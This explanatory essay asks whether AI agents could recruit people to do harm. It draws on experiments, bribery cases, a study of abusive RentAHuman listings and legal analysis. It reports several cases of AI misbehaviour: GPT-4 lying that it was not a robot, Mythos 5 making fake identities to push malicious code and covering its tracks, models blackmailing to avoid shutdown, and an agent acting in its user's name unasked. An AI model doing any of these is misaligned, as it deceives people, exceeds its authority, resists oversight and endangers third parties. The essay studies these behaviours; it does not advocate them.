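Even so, most refused. People carried out 42% of the instructions that called for full cheating, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The language model GPT-4 carried out 93% of the same kind of instructions.

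The researchers repeated this with a tax game, in which participants earned money from a sorting task and had to declare it. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross. People complied with 26% of the instructions to cheat fully, and GPT-4 with 61%. Both rates were lower than in the earlier game, and the two games differed in several ways besides the charity, so the charity's loss may not be why people were less willing to cheat.

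These are probably the most relevant acceptance rates from any of the experiments. The helpers knew what the other person wanted, knew it was dishonest and would gain by doing it. The sums were tiny, which should have made refusal easy, but the misdeed was also trivial and carried no risk of punishment. If more than half of people turn down an offer like that, the typical person isn't easy to recruit. But a recruiter who can ask thousands of people would still get more than enough helpers with an acceptance rate of 26% or 42%.

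#### Cheating through a machine

The same study found that people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. In an experiment with 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to give a machine an exact rule for every roll. The honest share fell to about 50% among those who chose which example data to train the machine on, and to about 15% among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

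For the last figure, Köbis and colleagues counted everyone who didn't choose the most accurate setting as cheating at least partially, even people who moved the dial only one notch towards profit. But the overall pattern was the same in a second experiment in which people could choose whether to use the machine. The researchers think vague goals let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat, and so without having to think of themselves as cheats.

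This matters mostly for an agent's own user, whose permission the agent may need. A user who would never approve a bribe might well approve "do whatever it takes to get the permit". An agent seeking its user's cooperation could then ask for this kind of vague approval, which is much easier to give than informed consent to a crime. The experiments didn't test this, since none of the machines in them had goals of its own or made a proposal.

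People may also treat an AI recruiter worse than a human one. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. People who would feel little guilt about breaking a rule for a machine might also feel little guilt about taking its money and doing nothing.

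### Offers to insiders

The stakes are much higher when criminals approach company employees. Three recent cases show quite different responses.

#### The Tesla employee

On 16 July 2020, a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, sent a WhatsApp message to an employee of an American company whom he had met four years earlier. The FBI's complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), calls the employer "Victim Company A". Fortune (2020) identified it as Tesla, and Elon Musk confirmed that the plot had targeted its Nevada factory.

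Kriuchkov flew to the United States and drove to Nevada. He spent several days with the employee and the employee's friends, took them on trips to Lake Tahoe and another beauty spot, and paid for everything. He was reluctant to appear in a photograph of the sunset. On 3 August, after an evening of heavy drinking, he told the employee that he worked for a group that would pay the employee $500,000 to put malware into Tesla's network. The group would then steal data and demand a ransom for not publishing it. When the employee hesitated, Kriuchkov offered to add some of his own share.

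Much of the negotiation that followed was about trust, and the group seems to have kept changing its mind about who should take the first risk. Kriuchkov first said that the group could pay part of the money up front. An accomplice then discussed cash, cryptocurrency and a security deposit with a guarantor, which resembles escrow. On 18 August, Kriuchkov said that the group would pay $1 million once the malware was in place, but that it had never paid anyone in advance and would not do so now. Three days later, he told the employee to do nothing until a bitcoin payment had arrived.

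The employee had already told Tesla about the offer, and Tesla had told the FBI. The company's report mentioned $500,000, so the employee had apparently come forward before the offer doubled. According to the complaint, the employee cooperated out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to Tesla, and did not ask for or receive any payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* reports that Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

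The case shows that half a million dollars and a personal acquaintance can fail to win over an insider. A human recruiter may also have to go to a lot of trouble. Kriuchkov travelled across the world, spent weeks on one person and was prosecuted in federal court. An AI system could make the same offer to many people without this expense or personal danger. But it couldn't spend time with them in person, as Kriuchkov did at Lake Tahoe, and an employee who was suspicious of an old acquaintance would probably be more suspicious of a stranger's email.

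#### The BBC reporter

While Joe Tidy was stalling the stranger who had offered him a share of a ransom in 2025, the attackers turned to pressure. They bombarded his phone with requests to approve a login, apparently hoping that he would accept one by mistake or out of annoyance. The BBC cut off his access to its systems as a precaution.

#### The Coinbase support agents

In May 2025, Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, announced that criminals had stolen personal data from tens of thousands of its customers by bribing overseas customer support agents. Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported in Fortune that the theft was the biggest security incident in Coinbase's history and could cost as much as $400 million.

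The agents' task was to copy customer records they could already see at work. These included names, addresses, pictures of identity documents and account balances, according to Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*. The criminals wanted the records so they could contact customers, pretend to be Coinbase and trick them into handing over their cryptocurrency. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) said that the agents had not exposed any passwords or funds, so the criminals couldn't empty anyone's account through the bribes alone.

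Coinbase described the bribes as "cash offers" but didn't say how large they were. Its security chief told Fortune (2025) that all the agents involved worked in India and that the company had fired them immediately. A support agent presumably earns far less than a Tesla engineer, and copying a record may feel much less serious than planting malware, so each bribe could have been far below $500,000.

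For months, Coinbase had been catching individual agents who looked up information they didn't need for their work, firing them, and warning customers who might have been affected. The company worked out that these agents had all been part of one campaign only on 11 May, when somebody emailed to demand $20 million for keeping quiet, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the attackers.

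Brian Armstrong, the company's chief executive, said the criminals had kept approaching agents in search of someone who would take a bribe. "Unfortunately, they were able to find a few bad apples," he said, according to Insurance Journal. Many agents had access to the same records, so the criminals could try another after a refusal. In the simple model of recruitment, the first report ends the effort, but here it continued after the company caught several helpers, one by one, without realizing they were part of the same plan.

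### Offers to strangers

Some jobs don't need an insider. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. The organiser had arranged the attack with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, over the messaging app Telegram, and had recruited others to carry it out. Police investigated the fire, and a court later jailed him and several of the others.

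This is a much more serious crime than anything in the experiments, and people agreed to it through a messaging app. A recruiter who never meets anyone in person is in much the same position as an AI system, so cases like this weaken the objection that nobody would commit a serious crime for a recruiter they knew only online. They don't show that these people would have accepted the job from an AI system. Some of them may have liked the cause or the excitement as well as the money.

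A recruiter who treats helpers as disposable also has less reason to care whether they are caught. By the time police arrest the people who burned down a warehouse, the damage is done, and the person who ordered the fire may be in another country. But an insider who is caught can no longer supply secrets, so one-off sabotage suits remote recruitment better than long-term spying does.

Money mules do a more ordinary job. They let criminals move stolen money through their personal bank accounts, usually for a share of it. The task is simple and can look like legitimate work. Some mules believe they are processing payments for a real company, while others suspect or know the truth. Their role tends to come to light when a bank notices odd transfers or a fraud victim complains, and whoever traces the money then finds the mule before the recruiter.

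Money mules are a partial answer to Patel's objection that somebody has to open a bank account in person. Criminals have the same problem and solve it by recruiting mules. But each mule leaves a record with a bank, so a recruiter who relies on many of them gives investigators many places to start.

### The offers nobody hears about

The ratio in these cases, two insiders who refused for every company whose employees accepted, is not a reliable measure of how often people refuse. An offer becomes public only if someone discovers it and has a reason to talk about it. We know about the BBC approach because the criminals happened to write to a journalist who covers cybercrime, and about the Tesla one because an employee came forward and prosecutors brought charges. If either person had ignored the messages, there would probably be no case to discuss.

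Bribes that succeed are even easier to miss. The helper and the recruiter both want to keep the bribe secret, and the employer may never notice that anything was taken. Coinbase might have kept treating its dishonest agents as separate cases if the criminals had quietly used the data instead of demanding a ransom.

These gaps bias the public record in two directions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 offers to insiders. Twenty people accept, ten report the offer and 970 ignore it. All ten reports become public, but only five of the acceptances do. The public record then contains 15 offers, a third of which were accepted. The true acceptance rate is 2%, so anyone who relied on the record would greatly overestimate how often people accept.

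The same record would make recruiting look riskier than it is. People accepted twice as often as they reported the offer, but the record contains two reports for every acceptance. Under the simple model, the recruiter's chance of getting five helpers before the first report is 13% with the true ratio, but would appear to be 0.4% with the recorded one.

Real records are probably worse than this, because companies don't publish most of the reports they get either. A firm that blocks a suspicious sender has little reason to announce it. The ratio could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether successful bribes or reported offers are more likely to stay private.

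Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers can count the people who refuse. But no ethics board would let them offer a random sample of employees $500,000 to sabotage a factory, so they can't measure the most important number, which is the share of employees who would accept an offer like that.

Recruiters would know more, but they aren't reliable witnesses. Kriuchkov told the Tesla employee that his group had successfully carried out several such projects, and he named some of the companies. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate to a nervous recruit. If he was telling the truth, employees at those companies had taken the money, and their names don't appear in any court file about the Tesla plot.

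## What AI systems have done when they needed people

In 2023, an early version of the language model GPT-4 hired a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and falsely told that person it was not a robot. OpenAI mentioned the episode briefly when it released the model, and it became the standard example of an AI system enlisting human help. *The TaskRabbit example*, published by Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test, includes much of the transcript. The evaluators did more of the work than the short version of the story suggests.

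The evaluators told the model in its prompt that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. They also gave it the goal of getting an account with 2Captcha, which solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. Opening the account required solving one, so the model's task was to "hire a human" to open it. The evaluators supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with a $250 balance and a false name, Mary Brown. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what the screen showed.

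In this set-up, the model wrote the job description, set the price at $20, chose a worker and sent the details for the new account. The worker had the account ready in about 15 minutes. Logging in required another CAPTCHA, which the model proposed handing to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model then sent the worker a screenshot.

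After solving the first CAPTCHA, the worker asked whether the client was a robot, adding a laughing reaction. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved a second CAPTCHA, and the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model went back to enter the answer, and the researcher stopped the test.

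TaskRabbit had logged the job as done about half an hour before the worker asked about robots. The worker therefore supplied the account in return for money, and the model's lie about a vision impairment secured at most one more puzzle answer. The worker might have given that answer without the lie, since someone who jokes about helping a robot may be happy to help one. The model seems to have invented the impairment itself, though the evaluators had already given it a false name to use.

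Vice noted that OpenAI later released a different version of GPT-4 from the one tested. The Alignment Research Center says it let people help the model past minor obstacles to explore abilities slightly beyond the model's reach. The test showed that a 2023 model could advertise a job, manage a worker and improvise a lie. It couldn't show whether a model would decide to hire anyone, because the prompt already specified hiring.

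### RentAHuman

Three years later, AI agents can hire people through the marketplace RentAHuman without a researcher operating the site for them. Patricia Tani and Alex Liteplo opened it on 1 February 2026, after Liteplo, a software engineer, had AI write the site in a day and a half. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that 130 people had offered their services by the morning after it opened and about 590,000 by March. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

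A developer can connect an agent to the site through an API, which accepts requests from any program, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. The agent searches for people by skill, location and hourly rate, then messages one of them or posts a listing, which the site calls a bounty. The worker does the job and uploads proof, such as a photograph stamped with its time and place. The agent's approval then releases the payment from escrow.

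Many people want this work, but there isn't much of it. Becher gives a figure of 11,300 active bounties in March, or one for every 52 workers, but there may have been fewer listings than that. One listing can ask for hundreds of people, and the 12,049 bounties advertised on the homepage in February exactly match the number of worker places in the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected. The March figure may also count places rather than listings.

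It is also unclear how many of the clients are agents. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, cut his rate to $5 an hour and still heard almost nothing. Becher writes that when Rogers did get a response, the supposedly autonomous bots were closely directed by founders who wanted to promote their AI start-ups. Tani told an interviewer that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, but that total could include jobs ordered by people.

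### What the 303 listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each listing was submitted because the server attached a prefix to the client's ID. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the website and 99 through programmatic channels, 52 of them through the API and 47 through MCP.

A job posted through a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an autonomous agent posted it, since a person can tell a chatbot "post this job for me" and the request would arrive through MCP. The count can also miss agents, because software that operates an ordinary browser looks like a person on the website.

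The researchers therefore looked for other signs of automation. The median gap between one programmatic listing and the next was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for listings from the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Many titles were nearly identical. Some listings included instructions to submit results to a web address that fed straight into a program.

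A few of those addresses pointed to 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably take this as a sign that software had pasted in its own settings without a person checking. A worker who followed the link would have reached their own computer, so the client could not have received the result that way.

This is good evidence that software posted many of the listings. It is much weaker evidence about who chose the jobs, since a person with twenty jobs in a spreadsheet and a simple script would produce the same bursts and repetitive titles.

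#### Six types of abuse

The two researchers independently judged which listings were relevant to security and sorted them into six types. Their agreement scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Type | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening batches of email accounts for the client |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as someone else in job interviews and daily meetings |
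| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 people |
| Login codes | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the client's link |

The study's abstract gives a median price of $25 per worker for the abuse. This covers all the listings except two joke offers of about $1 million. Thirty of the 35 listings in the table belong to types with a median of $13 or less, so most of the abuse was cheaper than the abstract suggests.

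The number of abusive listings is uncertain too. The six types add up to 35, or about 12% of all listings, but the count is 51, or 17%, in the study's test of simple screening rules. Many of the flagged listings combined a low price with a large number of places, so the extra 16 may be bulk jobs that didn't fit any of the six types, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Mehta and Deshkumar also write that 295 of the 303 listings had been at least partly filled. That can't be right, because 168 were still open and another 50 had been cancelled. The 295 looks like the number of filled worker places, which would be about 2.4% of the places on offer, though elsewhere they give the share as 0.8%. Either way, the site had matched very few people to jobs in its first three weeks.

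"Abuse" is too strong a word for some of what the researchers found. The reconnaissance group includes the calls to the library and a $10 request for photographs of a glacier with the location data attached. The researchers worry that similar requests could be used to scout a target, which is true, but so could a lot of honest work. A more worrying listing in the group asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

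#### Would people do the dubious jobs?

The site also recorded how often people viewed and applied for each listing, which gives some evidence of how readily people accept such offers. One listing offered $15 to open a new email account and register with a phone service using it. It drew 87 applications from 841 views, or about 10%. The average for the whole site was 5% or 9%, depending on which of the paper's two totals for applications is correct. People who viewed this job were therefore at least as likely to apply as they were for the average listing, even though the job probably broke another company's rules.

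Some jobs drew applicants even though the listing made the dishonesty fairly plain. The client who wanted a stand-in for job interviews asked for "discretion and confidentiality at all times" and offered about $1,800 for 30 hours. A related listing from the same client drew 72 applications. An offer of $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, which the researchers regard as recruitment of money mules, drew 35. The job involving login codes drew 79.

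Applying takes only a click and a message, and some of these applicants might have backed out after learning more. Everyone on the site was also looking for odd work, so they were probably more willing than most people. Still, nobody had to search the dark web or know a criminal to find them.

Both of the dishonest listings that the paper excerpts at length, for the email accounts and the interview stand-in, were posted through the ordinary website. The simplest explanation is consistent with this: people wanted these things done and used a new site to find help. Software posted some of the account-fraud listings, but this kind of fraud is old, and there is no need to suppose that an agent thought of it.

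### Agents as ordinary employers

On either count, more than four-fifths of the listings weren't abusive, and some appear to be from agents hiring people for legitimate work. An account called "Cursor Agent", after an AI coding tool, posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor. If the name is accurate, an assistant asked to write software was passing parts of the job to people. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest this could happen without the programmer knowing.

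An account named "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, with exact dimensions and holes for a camera. The listing included the line "I need a body," and 31 people applied. An account called "Clawdia" used MCP to request a cold Pepsi outside a Barcelona club. In July, JURIST described jobs such as checking whether a shop's address exists, filming an ordinary hour of daily life, and finding a tree that looks thirsty and watering it.

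All of these count as recruitment, and none seems harmful. They matter to the larger argument because an agent would follow the same steps to get a doorway photographed for a harmful plan as it would to get a tree watered. It would find a person, describe the task, check the result and pay.

AI agents sometimes mishandle money. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop, Claude at one point told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and it sold some goods at a loss. An agent that made similar mistakes when hiring people could leave them unpaid without intending to cheat them.

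Better business sense doesn't necessarily fix this. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that a newer Claude model set a record in a simulated vending business while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces with competitors and ignoring refunds. The suppliers and customers were simulated, and the test rewarded profit. But workers waiting for their pay are in much the same position as customers waiting for a refund, so an agent that aims only at profit may be a bad employer because it is competent.

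### Pressure on a software maintainer

In the most serious known case of an agent needing something from a particular person, the agent offered nothing in return. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

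UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, reports that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

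In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It needed approval from a maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

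When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who suspected a trap opened it only inside an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but judged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

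Nothing in the institute's account suggests that the agent offered the maintainer money or any other reward. The agent used social engineering, and its invented supporters are a good example of what Burkett called social proof. An agent would plausibly start with this approach because false accounts were free, while a bribe would have required money and revealed to the maintainer that something was wrong with the code.

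The evaluators had told the agent to find the data, and the agent chose this way of doing it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and UK AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the exercise. But UK AISI says agents also behaved this way in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

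#### Did the agent mean to harm anyone?

The agent's written reasoning is confusing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. If it sincerely believed they were, it thought it was attacking characters in an exercise.

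Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this excuse by rebuilding the exercise as a simulation and running it again. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

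This makes the excuse look like a rationalisation, although a model that answers a question correctly may not have considered it while working. In either case, the agent showed no sign of trying to hurt the developers. Running malicious code on somebody's computer was a step towards getting the data, but it could harm the computer's owner whatever the aim.

Enlisting other agents did work. A Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. They had the same goal and needed no persuading, so an agent that can get help from other agents may need people less.

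Other agents have pressured people rather than recruiting them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier experiments, in which models in invented scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. They also discuss an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code.

### Asking without paying

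Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes how the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass an email account, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks to show what it could do. When they asked Cass to report a pothole, it filed a complaint, then also wrote to Fry's member of parliament without being asked and signed Fry's name. When they asked it to buy 50 paperclips, it found a bargain but couldn't get past the anti-bot checks, and it ran up more than $100 in computing costs.

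Cass then designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop. The team told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory if it hadn't sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and emailed a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and what would happen if it missed the deadline, but nobody bought one.

This was an appeal to sympathy, and as far as Cass could know, an honest one. The only incentive it offered the people it wrote to was an ordinary sale, a mug for their money. Some people might help an AI system because they feel sorry for it, but the editor and the museum evidently hadn't done so by nine in the morning.

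People found it much easier to get things out of Cass. Fry joined the team's group chat from another phone, posing as "George", an engineer. The team had told Cass not to share anything sensitive with George. George claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could recover it only by disclosing everything. Cass handed over its passwords and posted them on a public website. An agent that gives up secrets this easily would be bad at conspiring, because a helper who turned against it could probably learn the rest of the plan by asking.

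#### An agent with $4.75

In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails that appeared to come from AI agents (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). One sender, which called itself Tenner, said its operator had given it a server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said the operator had also forbidden it to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks, or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

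Tenner announced in its first line that it was an AI. It reported that CAPTCHAs, blocks on its internet address and rules about new accounts had kept it off many websites. It said it had never got far enough to face an identity check. Gig sites such as Upwork and Fiverr were useless to it because their payments take days to arrive. It had also looked at a task market built for agents, where the advertised rewards were about twice the money in escrow.

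The email offered Schneier the findings for free and ended with "No ask," so it wasn't recruitment, although the other email suggested that he might like to link to its research. Tenner could hardly have recruited anyone, because its entire fund wouldn't have covered a fifth of the pay for the median RentAHuman job.

A reader asked Schneier how autonomous these senders were, since people sometimes pretend to be AI agents for attention or profit. "Possibly," he replied, adding that both emails read like AI writing. A person could still have chosen the recipient or told the agent to write. If the account is accurate, it suggests that an operator's rule can keep an agent honest about being an AI, which GPT-4 lied about. But Tenner also complained that websites blocked it whether or not it admitted to being an AI, which gives a less scrupulous agent a reason not to disclose it.

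#### Earning money to survive

Agents under financial pressure have also looked for work themselves. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a simulation with two agents whose budgets were 10,000 and one million tokens, the units of text that language models process. When a simulated job site required a real name and identity, one agent invented a name, birthday, address and education. It also claimed experience it didn't have when applying for a $120 spreadsheet job.

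The agent with the smaller budget earned nothing during its run, and wrote that it would "rather die honest" than get rich by breaking verification systems. Both agents had concluded that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know how either would treat a real employer. Neither agent tried to enlist people, as far as the published description shows.

### Sorting the cases

These cases differ in whose goal the agent was pursuing, what the people stood to gain, what they knew and whether anybody meant harm.

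| Case | Who set the goal | Reward offered | Deception | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | Evaluators | $20 and a tip | False name, lie about being a robot | None |
| Ordinary RentAHuman jobs | A person or an agent, often unclear which | Usually $25 or less | Unreliable label for the type of client | None apparent |
| Fraudulent RentAHuman listings | Probably people | Usually $1 to $150, or $60 an hour | Mostly of third parties, sometimes of workers | Yes, to third parties |
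| Mythos 5 and the maintainer | Evaluators, though the agent chose the method | None | False identities | Malicious code, against people the agent called simulated |
| MJ Rathbun | Unclear | None | Not the main method | Damage to a maintainer's reputation |
| Cass | Fry and Maginnis | A mug, at the normal price | Letter in Fry's name, none in the sales appeal | None |
| Tenner | Its operator | None | None known | None |
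| Survival simulation | The experimenter | None | Invented identity and experience | None apparent |

No case here shows an AI system paying people to further a harmful aim of its own. The TaskRabbit test involved a payment and a lie, but the evaluators had ordered the hiring and the purpose was harmless. Mythos 5 chose a harmful method without being told to and needed a person to complete it, but it was pursuing its evaluators' goal and offered no reward. The fraudulent listings combined payment with harm, but the likeliest explanation is that people were using a new tool to commit familiar crimes.

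An agent with its own aims could be hard to spot on RentAHuman. Its listing would probably be labelled "human", like almost all the others, and the task might be as ordinary as photographing a doorway. Mehta and Deshkumar could see only the public listings, not the messages between clients and workers. They found no such agent in 303 listings, but this is weak evidence that none was there.

The AISI exercise is more informative, because the institute reviewed all 122 runs, including what the agents wrote while reasoning. It found false identities, hidden instructions and an attempt to cover tracks, and did not report any bribes. But the institute doesn't list a payment account among the agents' tools, and the behavior of agents without money is weak evidence of whether they would pay people if they could.

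Cass comes closest to filling that gap. It had a payment card, a hard target and a threat against it, and it could have met the target by paying somebody to buy a mug. Human Resources Director reports no such payment. This is limited evidence, because it covers one agent on one night, and that agent had already failed to buy paperclips.

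## Helpers who know, suspect or do not know: who is responsible

The law treats a worker who photographs a doorway for a burglar very differently depending on whether they know about the burglary. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act, and no court currently recognises an AI system as having a mind. If an AI system hires people who don't know they are helping with a crime, it may be hard to find anyone to hold responsible.

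### What the helper knows

Suppose an AI agent offers a driver $80 to collect ten boxes from an office building's loading bay and take them to a storage unit. The boxes contain new laptops that belong to a company upstairs.

A driver who takes away boxes of someone else's laptops, believing that the client owns them, is an unwitting helper. The driver hasn't committed theft, because theft requires dishonesty.

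Another driver might notice that the job pays three times the usual rate, suspect that something is wrong and carefully avoid finding out. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts often treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the person believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A careless driver who never wondered about the boxes would meet neither requirement.

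A driver might also know that the laptops are stolen but assume that the client is a human thief, an easy mistake on a marketplace that labels almost every client "human". The mistake makes little difference to the driver's guilt, because theft doesn't depend on who suggested it. Finally, a driver might know both that the laptops are stolen and that the client is an AI system, in which case the driver may be the only human involved who intends a crime.

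A helper's knowledge can also change during the job. If a security guard runs after the van shouting that the boxes aren't the client's, a driver who keeps going can no longer claim to be unwitting.

### Dividing the job

An agent can keep its helpers ignorant more easily if it gives each only a small part of the plan. Besides the driver, an agent stealing the laptops might hire one worker to photograph the loading bay, another to note when deliveries arrive, and a third to rent the storage unit. Each of these three jobs could seem innocent, because a surveyor might want the photographs, a courier firm might want the delivery times, and all sorts of people rent storage units.

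The theft itself is harder to disguise. The photographer needs no explanation, but the driver has to believe that the client owns the boxes, which probably requires a lie. The lie also has to remain believable when the driver talks to whoever is working at the loading bay.

Dividing the work has other drawbacks. If each of the four workers independently has a 90% chance of doing their job correctly, the chance that all four do is only 66%. The agent could hire two people for each of the first three jobs and need only one of each pair to succeed. That would raise the chance to 87%, but seven people would know something about the plan, and it would still depend on a single driver.

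Workers who don't know the purpose of a job also can't correct the plan. Someone asked only for photographs probably wouldn't mention that the loading bay closes early on Fridays, because they wouldn't know about the theft.

JURIST describes a plan that avoids some of these problems. A client wants to learn a person's daily routine, so an agent pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is outside a third address at night. The client wants only information, so nobody has to commit an obvious crime at the end. Splitting up the work therefore seems better suited to gathering information than to theft. JURIST also notes that an agent could write hundreds of such tasks in the time a person takes to write an email. This makes planning less work, but it doesn't make the workers more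 reliable.

### Krook's criminal mastermind

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook asks who would be guilty if an AI agent organised a crime by hiring people. He lists three scenarios in his introduction.

In one, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent goes beyond this lawful instruction and sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to establish the company and organise the meetings. The user never wanted this and finds out only afterwards.

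In another, the user is anonymous and nobody can recover the original instructions, so investigators can't tell whether the agent did what the user wanted. The hired workers may be the only people the police can identify, and Krook warns that this could give the police a strong incentive to find a way to blame them.

In the remaining scenario, a team of agents hires people, and some agents may take instructions from others. Each branch may know only its own part, as in a terrorist organisation with separate cells. The further the crime is from the user's original instruction, the harder it is to show that the user intended or foresaw it.

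The paper's body adds two more scenarios, one in which a user deliberately has an agent commit a crime and one in which a group of users each contribute instructions.

#### Innocent agents and accessories

Krook's analysis relies largely on two established legal rules. One is the innocent agent principle, which applies when someone uses an unwitting person to commit a crime. ("Agent" here means a human being.) The law treats the unwitting person as an instrument and the planner as the one who committed the crime. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she knew nothing about the poison. Similarly, a person who sent the unwitting driver to collect the laptops would be guilty of stealing them.

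Accessory liability applies to people who knowingly help or encourage a crime. Under Britain's Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, a court can treat them as if they had committed the crime themselves. They must intend to help and know the essential facts that make the act criminal, but they don't need to know every detail. In 1978, the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had guided a car to a pub in Northern Ireland. He knew that a terrorist attack was planned but not what form it would take. A helper who knows that some serious crime is coming may still be liable even if they avoid learning the specifics.

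An accessory can be guilty even if nobody can convict the main offender, so a person who knowingly helps an AI agent can't avoid liability just because courts can't try software. Legally, the agent is not a person and has no guilty mind. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail as his chatbot did would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

#### How big is the gap?

Krook argues that these rules leave a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines that their makers can't predict or control. He considers four parties (user, AI agent, developer and worker) in each of five scenarios, giving 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in only one, where the user deliberately orders a crime. Liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and he finds the party not liable in the other nine.

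This count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which current law can't hold liable in any scenario, just as it can't hold a tool liable. Another is the anonymous user, who escapes liability because nobody can find them. That is a serious problem for the police, but it doesn't show a gap in the law, any more than an unidentified burglar shows a gap in the law on burglary.

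More importantly, a crime doesn't need four guilty parties. We need to know whether there is a scenario in which nobody is responsible, and we can't learn that by counting the parties separately.

Krook also gives a history of RentAHuman that conflicts with other accounts. Tani and Liteplo launched the site in February 2026, a month after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened. Krook writes that Matt Schlicht created RentAHuman in 2025 as a spin-off from Moltbook. The error doesn't affect his legal argument, which requires only that agents can hire people.

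### What existing law already covers

Whether anyone is criminally responsible depends mostly on whether a user or developer intended the crime and whether the helper knew about it.

| Did a user or developer intend the crime? | Did the helper know? | Who could be guilty under existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both of them |
| Yes | No | The user or developer, acting through an innocent agent |
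| No | Yes | The helper |
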